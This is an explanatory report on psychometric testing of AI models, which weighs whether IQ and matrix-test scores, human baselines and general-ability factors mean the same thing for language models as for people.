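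Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored an IQ of 145 on the Mensa test, with 33 of 35 items correct, but they were about 20 or 25 percentage points apart on VRIQ's abstract matrices, depending on the effort setting. On the Mensa test, o3 scored 136, with 30 of 35 items correct (86 percent), but it solved only 35.5 percent of VRIQ's abstract matrices. The tests differ in both items and presentation, so no single cause explains the drop, but no one could have predicted the lower figure from the IQ score.

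Claude Opus 5 scored 40 points higher on matrices with realistic images than on abstract ones. The two sets contain different items, and people also scored higher on the realistic set, but by only 8 points. The model may have had more trouble making out the meaningless shapes, which Raven chose to isolate reasoning, than familiar objects.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the two models with perfect Mensa scores. Those models may do much better than the ones they tested.

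### Whether the errors come from seeing or reasoning

To find out why models fail, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose 209 puzzles with realistic images, 98 of which were matrices. A person could describe each puzzle fully in words without giving away the rule. They asked each model to describe the puzzle and then solve it. Another model judged whether the description was right, and agreed with human judges on 93 percent of the descriptions.

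GPT-4o, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still gave wrong answers to between 9 and 12 percent of the puzzles they had described correctly. It is tempting to conclude that they saw these puzzles properly and reasoned badly. The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often each model was right after a faulty description, and those results complicate the story:

| | Correct answers after a correct description | Correct answers after a faulty description |
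|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered wrongly when its description was faulty, but a faulty description made almost no difference to the two newer models' results. Either their descriptions left out details that the models still used, or the judge rejected descriptions that were good enough. In both cases, the description is a poor record of what the model had to work with, so a correct description does not prove that a later error came from reasoning. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that the model may work on the problem before it writes the description.

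The researchers also gave the models accurate descriptions of the puzzles along with the pictures. This raised matrix scores by 15 percentage points for LLaVA, the weakest model, and by 10 for a small version of Qwen, but by only 2 for GPT-4o, which had described most puzzles correctly on its own. In a separate experiment, the researchers let o3 enlarge, rotate and crop the pictures and run code. Its score on abstract matrices rose from 35.5 to 46.8 percent, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from a closer look and how much from extra computation.

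### Words, pictures and the form of the answer

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compared text and pictures more directly in a benchmark called NeuroCognition. They took 140 picture items from RAVEN and wrote software that generated 200 text matrices of letters and other characters. Across ten models, scores were generally higher on text than on pictures.

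People showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on pictures than on text. In a pilot study, nine people who took each text version averaged 43 percent with options and 44 percent without. For the pictures, Haznitrama and colleagues quote a human average of 81.4 percent from the RAVEN paper, which actually gives 84.4 percent. This discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. But different people solved different items in the two formats, so the gap of nearly 40 points does not show how much harder the same matrix becomes when written in characters. Nine people are also too few for a precise average, so the best models' lead over them on text is weak evidence of a general advantage over people.

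The picture items come from the original RAVEN, not the corrected I-RAVEN, so a model could find the right answer by comparing the options with one another, without working out the rules. Unlike Hu and colleagues' network, these models had not been trained on RAVEN's options, so they may not have used this shortcut. Repeating the test with balanced options would show whether the shortcut had raised their scores.

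The text version shows how much the form of the answer matters, because the models solved the same 200 items twice, once by choosing among eight options and once by writing out the missing cell:

| | Choosing an option | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the three models when it had answer options and highest when it had none. Options let a solver eliminate wrong answers or check a guess, which probably helped the other two models, but they can also distract. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on the multiple-choice text items rose when they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that allowed it. They suggest that long reasoning gave the models more chances to be misled by wrong options.

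A limit on response length can change a model's score. Haznitrama and colleagues turned reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on the matrices because, with it on, the models had reached the limit before giving an answer. Leaving it on would have lowered both scores, and a reader might have taken the models for weaker reasoners.

The software around a model can greatly affect its score. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the organisers' software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's.

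## Does a machine's score measure what a human's score measures?

A tester can use new items and publish both the format and the software, and people may still disagree about what the score means. An IQ supports a conclusion about a machine's reasoning only with the help of an argument like this:

1. The system has an IQ of 145.
2. Among people like those in the norm group, an IQ of 145 indicates a high level of general reasoning and predicts good performance on other tasks.
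3. In this system, an IQ of 145 indicates and predicts the same things.
4. So the system has a high level of general reasoning.

There is good evidence that the claim holds for people, at least those with plenty of schooling. The dispute is about whether it also holds for machines.

Some machines' scores plainly don't measure what a human's score measures. Barrett and colleagues' network could solve most new matrices of a familiar kind but do nothing else, and one of Hu and colleagues' networks usually chose the right answer without seeing the matrix. A person with similar scores could also hold a conversation and add up a bill. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a machine has wider abilities, and researchers have to establish the link between the two for each kind of system. The answer is less obvious for language models, which can do far more than those networks.

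### Why human norms may not apply

According to Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, nobody has shown measurement invariance, in Meredith's sense, for language models. They compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

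They argue, first, that test makers choose items and interpret scores using the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not belong to that population, so the item difficulties and loadings estimated from those answers need not hold for the model. Second, the trait itself may not transfer. Psychologists arrived at their list of human traits by observing how people differ from one another, and models may differ from one another in other ways.

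Fast processing, for example, tends to go with high mental ability in people, so some intelligence tests measure it. But Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, point out that small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Judging models' intelligence by their speed would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

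Sühr and colleagues present data on personality, not reasoning. They gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on open-mindedness was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 across the GPT-4 runs. Squared, these loadings mean that open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variation in people's answers and about 6 percent of the variation in GPT-4's.

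This evidence is weaker than it looks. The human answers came from 470 different people, while the others came from one model whose answers varied only because the software picks words partly at random. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes between attempts would also be poor evidence of whether the item separates open-minded people from others. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they did so because nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be.

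Research on attitudes suggests the same conclusion as their example. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined tests of sexism, racism and morality. Sühr and colleagues report that the models' scores did not match how the models behaved in related tasks.

A model can resemble people more easily on these personality questionnaires than on an ability test. Many questionnaire items are scored in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option can end up near the human average on every trait. On a matrix test with eight options, the same strategy gets about one item in eight right. A high score on new matrix items therefore rules out far more alternative explanations than an ordinary personality profile does, but not a shortcut like the one in RAVEN's answer options.

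### Ranking models without measuring a trait

Sühr and colleagues also discuss an opposing view, which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt set out in 2025. On this view, a benchmark needs only to rank models, not to measure a trait. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known collections of labelled photographs, models' accuracy changed a good deal, but their ranking stayed much the same. Later studies found similar stability elsewhere.

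This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to track progress. Sühr and colleagues accept it, but add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, which competing language models rarely are. Their example is MMLU, a set of exam questions with 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A company could raise its model's average by training it on law, but it would be absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence. On matrices, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on the Mensa test but finished at least 20 percentage points apart on VRIQ's abstract items.

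An IQ also compares a model with people, not just with other models. Suppose a new version of a test lowered every model's score by ten items and left people's scores unchanged. The models would keep the same order, but every comparison between a model and a person would change. So even if benchmarks rank models perfectly, using a norm table to convert their scores to IQs still needs a separate justification.

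### Similar totals from different items

Better evidence comes from ability tests that both people and models have taken. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues treated chatbots as a second group of test takers and looked for items that were unusually hard or easy for them. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots answered each test 20 times.

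In chemistry the totals were close. The published percentages imply that students averaged 15.7 correct answers and the chatbots 16.8. But they got there on different items:

| What the chemistry item required | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the conservation of matter to a whole system | 48% | 98% |
| Tracking a solution's concentration over several steps | 43% | 92% |
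| Interpreting a diagram of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Seeing what "the same conditions" implies about gases | 78% | 37% |

Zeinfeld and colleagues matched students and chatbots by their scores on the rest of the test, then used logistic regression to flag items that still favoured one side. The method flagged ten items on each test. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. On the entrance exam, the method flagged no items in any run. In chemistry, it flagged seven items at least once, including four of the original ten, but only one of those four was flagged in more than two runs.

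A student and a chatbot with equal totals often had different strengths. Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots did well on items that a formal rule can settle, including those designed to catch common misconceptions, and worse on items with diagrams or subtle wording. The study has weaknesses, since twenty runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to a sample of twenty students, the older and newer versions performed very differently, and the newer ones may have seen the items in training. Neither test consisted of matrices. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that the same total reflects the same abilities in students and chatbots.

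Researchers can also check whether people and models find the same items hard. Rushton and colleagues found that different groups of people largely find the same Raven's items hard. But models keep much of the human order of difficulty on some tests and much less of it on others, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which reviews attempts to use models in place of human test takers when trying out new items. In one study, ten models systematically underestimated how hard people found the 1,031 items of a Brazilian national exam.

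Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, made the broadest comparison. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with published data from people. One task was to repeat a list of digits. With nine digits, the models got 75 percent right and people 33 percent. When they had to reverse just three digits, the models got 61 percent right and people 96 percent. The digits stayed in view for the models, so their scores on long lists don't measure memory. But no group of healthy adults would show this combination, and a psychologist who saw only the first result would predict the second badly.

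The models were also worse than people at handling distractions. In the Stroop task, the test taker names a colour while ignoring a word that may spell out a different one. A conflicting word lowered people's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent and the models' from 93 to 56 percent. The gap was much smaller among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Across the 13 tasks, though, models with more parameters were not consistently closer to people.

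These results do not cover the strongest commercial models, and none of the tasks was a matrix test. No people took the text versions, so some of the differences may come from turning the tasks into text. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and ten newer models similar versions of a memory task in which the test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember which boxes they had opened, and 0.98 when they could see their past moves. Several models scored near zero on the hardest picture version even when they could see every past move, so their trouble was in using the information.

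Not all the models differed from people in this way. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which parts of the tests each model and each person did worse on. The patterns for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's matched one another's. The other eight models showed no match, or tended to do worse where people did better. This hints that whether a machine's score measures what a human's does may depend on the model, but the comparison included only eleven people and ten models.

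### A general factor in models

The case for treating a person's matrix score as evidence of broader ability depends on *g*, the general factor in people's test scores. If models that do well on one test also do well on others, a similar factor should appear in their scores. Several research groups have looked for one by analysing the scores of models instead of people.

In 2024, the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed language models' test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes their work in detail. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They expected to find the same abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the scores. The structure that fit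 had a general factor behind every test, which accounted for 66 percent of the variation, and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. They named the general factor "artificial general ability".

Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. In CogBattery, the main dimension accounted for 39 percent. In both studies, models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, much as people do. The percentages come from different methods and sets of tests, so the gap between them does not show that the factor is weaker in one group of models than in the other.

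The number of factors depends partly on what researchers put into the analysis. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to the answers that 5,055 models gave to 858 questions. They correspond roughly to solving mathematical problems, common sense about everyday procedures, and resisting popular misconceptions. The researchers chose three factors because the results were then stable and made sense, so their analysis does not refute a general factor. But it shows that a single score leaves out patterns that a user might care about.

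A general factor in both people and models could still summarise different things. Among people, tasks of the same kind usually have more in common than tasks of different kinds. Hou and colleagues tested this in models by grouping 13 tasks under headings such as working memory and cognitive control. Knowing a model's scores on the other tasks in a group hardly improved predictions of its score on the remaining one, and about 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well as the psychological ones. The test was probably sensitive enough to detect groupings as strong as those in people, because it nearly always distinguished such groupings from random ones in a simulation.

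Correlations between particular tasks also differed. Repeating digits and the Stroop task, for example, correlated at .44 among models but only .06 among people. Researchers therefore should not assume that a model's score on one "working memory" test predicts its other working memory scores better than it predicts anything else.

The evidence on the matrices themselves is very limited. In people, they are among the mental tests that correlate most strongly with the others. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on picture matrices correlated at only .09 with their average on other benchmarks, but at .87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. That pattern would fit a narrow skill at visual puzzles better than general reasoning. But the .87 comes from six models, and if the .09 comes from all ten in the study, the true correlation could be anywhere from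 about −.6 to .7. Scores on picture matrices may also depend so much on how well a model sees the figures that they hide what models have in common.

### Ability or training compute

Unlike people, models have makers who decide how large they are and how much calculation to use in training them (training compute). Larger models with more training tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns argues that when researchers leave size out of the analysis, the factor they extract is often a stand-in for size.

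Two skills could be related only because both improve with model size. If each correlates at .8 with size, they will correlate at .8 × .8 = .64 across models of different sizes, but at zero among models of the same size. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size correlate among children of mixed ages because both increase with age, not because a single ability underlies them.

The studies agree that size matters but not on how much:

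| | Share of variation in the main factor that goes with model size |
|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 591 models | 25% |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023), 29 models | 49% |
| Hou and colleagues, 54 models | 64% |

The last two figures are the squares of correlations of .70 and .80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the first comes from a fitted curve. Burnell and colleagues, whose study Kearns also describes, found three factors, and their figure is for the largest. If size accounts for only a quarter of the variation, calling the factor a "stand-in for size" is too strong. But a small model can be trained with more compute than a large one, so none of these figures shows how much of the variation compute itself accounts for.

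Hou and colleagues tested the idea by removing the effect of size from the scores on every task. The main dimension's share of the variation fell from 39 to 27 percent, so something other than size also linked the scores. It could be a general ability, better training data, or skill at following instructions. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and the dominant factor disappeared. This model also fitted the scores better than the usual factor analysis and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method that ignores measurement error.

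Even a perfect correlation between the factor and compute would not prove that the factor is something other than ability, because compute could produce the ability. Age and schooling raise children's reasoning scores, but that doesn't mean the scores measure only age and schooling. It is harder to tell whether compute improves one general capacity or many separate skills at once, because both explanations predict a general factor. Psychologists face the same problem with schooling, which raises scores on many tests without clearly raising *g*.

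### From test scores to work

Measuring traits is useful in practice because nobody can test a system on every task it may meet. Wang and colleagues hope that researchers will one day be able to use measurements of a few underlying abilities to predict how well an AI system would do as a medical assistant, for example. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the abilities resemble human ones, as long as the predictions are right.

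Models' scores on one set of tests often predict their scores on another. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, models' average scores on their three tests correlated at .86 with their average scores on 11 other benchmarks. Among people of the same age, scores on Raven's matrices and the Mill Hill vocabulary scale correlate at only about .5. But the models ranged from weak to strong, and a wide range of ability raises correlations, as it would if five-year-olds and teenagers were tested together.

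A buyer usually compares only the best few. If a correlation of *r* holds across all models, then in a group whose test scores are only *k* times as spread out, the correlation is

*rk* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

as long as the relation is a straight line with an even scatter around it. With *r* at .86 and *k* at a quarter, the correlation falls to about .39. A benchmark can be an excellent guide to the difference between a weak model and a strong one, and a poor guide to the difference between two strong ones.

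Results from the research group Epoch AI fit this pattern. In November 2026 it published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which compared six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. But when Epoch graded the work tasks by hand, Fable averaged 82 percent of the standard Epoch expects of employees, and Astra averaged 65 percent. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

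One employer's tasks cannot show which model is better in general, and the 17-point difference does not prove that test scores predict less for machines than for people. Job test scores can be only weakly related to supervisors' ratings, so two employees with equal scores could also perform very differently at work. A fair comparison would need many models and many kinds of work.

There is reason to expect more surprises from machines, though, because a test for people leaves out anything every candidate can do. Such items would not distinguish one candidate from another. The tester can assume that a person has these untested abilities, but not that a machine does. This is how ChatGPT could have a verbal IQ of 155 and still fail to name the father of Sebastian's children.

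Professional exams have the same gap. In VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that bar exams overemphasise knowledge of the law and neglect practical skills that are hard to test on a computer. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. A law graduate may misremember a case but is very unlikely to invent one without noticing, so examiners have had no reason to test for it.

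### Culture and training as sources of error

Some of these problems resemble those psychologists face when they use a test in another country. A person who has never seen a grid of figures may score below their real ability, and so may a machine that reasons well but has trouble making out the figures. Training can cause the opposite error, by giving a machine so much practice on similar puzzles that its score overstates its ability on other tasks.

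The Rasch model shows how the two errors combine. Let *t* be the advantage from training on similar material and *v* the disadvantage from the picture format. For an item of difficulty β, the log-odds of a correct answer are then

θ + *t* − *v* − β

On a test of 36 items whose difficulty is zero, a machine whose ability θ is also zero would average 18 correct if nothing distorted its score. If only *t* is 1, it averages 26.3, and if only *v* is 1, it averages 9.7. On a scale where 6 items make one standard deviation, each error shifts the score by about 21 IQ points. If both *t* and *v* are 1, the errors cancel out and the machine averages 18 again. An ordinary score could therefore contain two large errors, and no one could detect either from the answers alone.

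Errors of this size are plausible. The gap between the public and unpublished tests was 20 points for o3, and the gap between words and pictures was 36 points for o1 Pro, though neither gap measures *t* or *v* alone.

The comparison with cultural differences is imperfect. An unschooled child has had too little exposure to the test makers' culture, but a language model may have had too much, because its training text can include puzzle books, advice for test takers and discussions of the test items themselves. That is more exposure than any schoolchild gets. Practice can also improve a machine's performance much more than a person's. People gain a few IQ points from retaking a test, while networks like Barrett and colleagues' have learned to solve matrices by training only on matrices.

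Members of a culture also share habits that change slowly, so a psychologist who studies some members learns something about the rest. But each company trains its models in its own way and may change its methods with every release, so a correction worked out for one model may be wrong for the next. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so the models available to researchers may not be a fair sample of those that exist.

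The most important difference is that unfamiliarity is a natural first explanation when a person does badly on an unfamiliar test, but not when a machine does. All people belong to one species, and they learn to talk, plan and solve everyday problems wherever they grow up. When the Kpelle participants paired a knife with a potato, researchers therefore had good reason to suspect that they could also sort by category, and they could. A machine's low score may come from the format or from weak reasoning, and only further evidence can show which.

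### Reasoning without a comparable score

None of this shows that machines cannot reason. When measurement invariance fails, two groups' scores are not comparable, but both groups may still have the ability. For example, a memory test failed to meet the standard for comparing averages between the United States and Japan. That failure does not imply that people in either country lack memory.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes a similar point about personality and attitudes to risk. Questionnaires made for people may fail because models have no stable dispositions, or because items about going to parties make little sense for something without a body. The paper therefore warns against concluding too soon that models lack such dispositions. Melanie Mitchell was similarly cautious about whether models reason like humans.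 When VentureBeat asked about GPT-4's exam results, Mitchell said that models make errors unlike human ones and that nobody should assume they generalise as people do, but did not claim that they could never reason like humans.

Since then models have given much better evidence of reasoning than any exam could. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found. The announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. He said that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The software around the model greatly affected its score, so the result describes the model and software together. But the solver has to figure out how each new puzzle works,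 so stored answers would be little help.

Achievements like these count as evidence because of what the problems require. They would count even if no person had ever attempted the same problems, so they do not depend on a norm table or on measurement invariance. They do not show that a system reasons equally well about everything, since a model can be strong in mathematics and still misread a simple grid of shapes. An IQ score also ranks the system among people, and the evidence so far does not justify treating that rank as a level of general reasoning.

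## How to compare people and machines on a test

A comparison between people and machines can be useful without turning anyone's score into an IQ. Suppose a machine solves 64 of 75 puzzles and a group of people averages 60. Someone might draw any of these conclusions from that result:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The machine solved more of these puzzles than these people did | The same puzzles and scoring rules, and an account of how each side took the test |
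| It will do better on other puzzles of this kind | Puzzles that represent the whole kind and that the machine has not met before, and people who represent a larger group |
| It has more general ability | Results on very different tasks, and evidence that the scores reflect the same ability in people and machines |

Counting correct answers is mostly enough to show who solved more of these 75 puzzles. A claim about other puzzles also has to allow for chance in which ones were on the test. If the 75 were drawn at random from a large collection, the machine's success rate on the whole collection could be anywhere from about 77 to 93 percent. A lead of four puzzles might disappear with another draw, although comparing results puzzle by puzzle reduces the uncertainty if people and the machine tend to miss the same ones.

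Even a large lead on thousands of puzzles would not establish a lead in general ability. The trait being measured would also have to mean the same thing in models as in people, a condition that Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call "construct equivalence" in *Large language model psychometrics*. At a workshop on this problem, described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), participants discussed the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name, and found almost no agreement on what "reasoning" means in a machine.

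### Which people set the human level

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a company that uses a human baseline should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they had. It should also report which statistic it used and how the human test differed from the machine's.

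Such details can determine whether people or machines score higher. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid.

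One group was 40 people from a university job board, who earned $30 and worked while an experimenter watched over a video call. They solved about 90 percent of the puzzles. The other group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They earned $5 plus 10 to 20 cents for each correct answer, worked unsupervised and had to switch between two screens to see the examples. They solved about 80 percent. A machine that solves 64 of 75 puzzles, or 85 percent, is therefore below human level when compared with the first group and above it when compared with the second.

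The two averages cannot show whether the difference came from pay, supervision, the screens or the people themselves. The online figure also leaves out 13 of the 233 recruits, who solved ten puzzles or fewer. If those 13 had worked through the whole set and solved ten each, the average would have been about 76 percent. It is reasonable to leave out people who barely tried, but then a machine's failed runs need to be left out too. Both groups also had three attempts at each puzzle, with feedback, so a machine that gets one attempt is taking a harder test.

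The choice between an average person and a pooled panel can matter even more. A panel solves a puzzle if enough of its members do, however many others fail. Two later versions of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-2 and the game-like ARC-AGI-3, have both kinds of figure:

| Test | Individual people | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% of puzzles for the average person | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% of attempts finished the game | 100% |

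*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the ARC-AGI-2 figures. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* is the source of the ARC-AGI-3 figures, and lists 342 attempts at 25 games, 145 of them successful. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished every game. ARC Prize revised or removed games that were too hard.

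With about ten players per game, requiring two to finish is an easy standard to meet. If each player has a 42 percent chance of finishing, at least two out of ten will do so about 96 percent of the time. Even at a 20 percent chance, a game would meet the standard 62 percent of the time. The 100 percent shows that some people can finish each game, not that any one person scored 100 percent.

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each person had 90 minutes and earned $5 for every game they finished, plus a base payment that ARC Prize gives as about $130 in one account and $115 in another. People tried about nine games each, or about ten minutes per game, so they may have left some games unfinished because they ran out of time or chose to try an easier one.

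ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the human baseline for each level of a game as the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Previously, the second-best player set the baseline, and a single lucky run could distort it. The median excludes people who got stuck, so when GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, it beat the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical player.

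### "Which Humans?"

All these samples came from a narrow part of the world's population. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected to comparing AI models with "humans" as if people everywhere thought alike. They put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Among the 49 countries with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant the country, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −.70).

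This correlation comes from questions about topics such as religion, trust and politics, although the paper's abstract presents it as a result about cognitive tasks. The questions have no right answers, so the correlation is not evidence of how well GPT reasons.

The evidence on thinking comes from a smaller task, in which people choose the two most closely related of three words. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone can pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. Out of 31 populations, the people whose choices were closest to GPT's were those in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from visitors to one website, who may not be typical of their countries.

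Neither pairing is wrong, just as the Kpelle participants were not wrong to pair a knife with a potato. But a test that gave credit only for pairing by category would favour a model trained mainly on Western text over many of the people it was compared with.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), a later study that also concerns values, compared five models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the closest to the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, was the least close. In 2026, IT Brief Australia quoted Atari's advice to be "allergic to the term human" in such comparisons.

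The advice also applies to matrix tests, for the simpler reason that average human scores differ between samples. A machine that got 25 of 36 items right on the Coloured version would score well above the average of the Indian government-school pupils and well below that of the Hong Kong pupils. Calling its score "human level" would hide which sample it was compared with.

### Designs that separate the explanations

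A machine may do well on a test because its training data included the items. Newly written items avoid this problem, but they may also be harder. Researchers can check whether they are by giving both people and machines parallel forms, which are two versions of the same test.

Suppose people average 25 out of 35 on a public form and 22 on a new one, while a machine scores 33 and 24. If all the items on a form are equally hard, the Rasch model implies that the new form's extra difficulty would lower a score as high as the machine's by only about one point, but the machine's score fell by nine. Earlier exposure to the public items could explain the other eight points, though the new form might also contain rules that are difficult for the machine. TrackingAI's two tests lack such a comparison.

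Changing a rule detects memorised answers more directly. If the dots in this report's first matrix fell from three to one along each row instead of rising, the answer would be a cross with one dot, not three. A solver who has memorised the original will tend to give the old answer, while one who works out the rule should do about as well as before.

To find out how much of a machine's difficulty comes from seeing the figures, researchers can present the same items as pictures and as text. People should also be tested on both versions, in randomly assigned groups, because the text may be harder or easier for everyone. The design does not suit every puzzle. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes out of their experiment with text descriptions because describing them in words would have lost important details or given away the solution.

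Wrong answers can show differences that total scores do not. In Ahn and colleagues' study, people who got a puzzle wrong often drew the same wrong grid. A grid of nine squares can be coloured in a billion ways with ten colours, so these matches are very unlikely to be chance and suggest a shared misunderstanding. If a machine drew the same wrong grids, that would be some evidence that it had misread the puzzle in the same way.

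Hou and colleagues found a case where people and models looked alike until the researchers examined the errors. The test taker reads a sequence of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Both were more likely to answer "match" wrongly when a letter had appeared recently but not two places earlier. But the models also answered "match" for 33 percent of the other non-matching letters, compared with 7 percent for people.

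### Putting people and machines on one scale

Item-response models, such as the Rasch model, can analyse people's and machines' answers together. An extended version gives the log-odds that a machine solves an item as

*a*(θ − β − δ)

where θ is its ability and β is the item's difficulty for people. The number *a* shows how sharply the item separates strong from weak test takers, and δ is any extra difficulty the item has for machines. An item with a large δ shows differential item functioning between people and machines.

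Estimates of ability then depend on which items a machine solves, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out. Suppose a test has ten items with β and δ at zero, and five separate test takers sharply (*a* = 2) while five do so weakly (*a* = 0.5). One machine solves all the sharp items and two of the weak ones, and another solves two sharp items and all the weak ones. Both score 7 out of 10, but their best-fitting abilities are about 1.3 and 0.05. On a new item of zero difficulty with *a* = 1, the model gives the first machine a 79 percent chance of success and the second 51 percent.

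That may or may not improve on the plain total, depending on where the values of *a* come from. An item that separates strong from weak people may not separate strong from weak machines, and using the values estimated from people for both would give machines higher scores for resembling able people.

The model also cannot separate a shift in δ that affects every item from a difference in ability. This is the problem of anchor items again, but harder, because there is less reason to trust that any given item is equally hard for people and machines of equal ability. Experiments that change the format can supply some of the missing evidence. None of this is possible when a company publishes only total scores, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers to release the answers to individual items.

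Machines are also in short supply as test takers. Psychologists can recruit thousands of people who have little to do with one another, but there are far fewer models, and those from one company often share training data and methods. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information related models provide:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* the average number in a family and ρ the correlation between members of the same family. Hou and colleagues' 54 models came from 23 families, so *m* is about 2.3. If ρ were 0.8, the 54 models would provide about as much information as 26 unrelated ones. If half the models solved an item, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way, so only large differences from people would be detectable. Running the same models again would add little information.

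Hou and colleagues accounted for related models by resampling whole families when they calculated margins of error. The models' excess of wrong "match" answers was 26 percentage points, with a margin from 16 to 34, which is too large to blame on a few related models. The same may not hold for small differences on single items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities fell into clusters.

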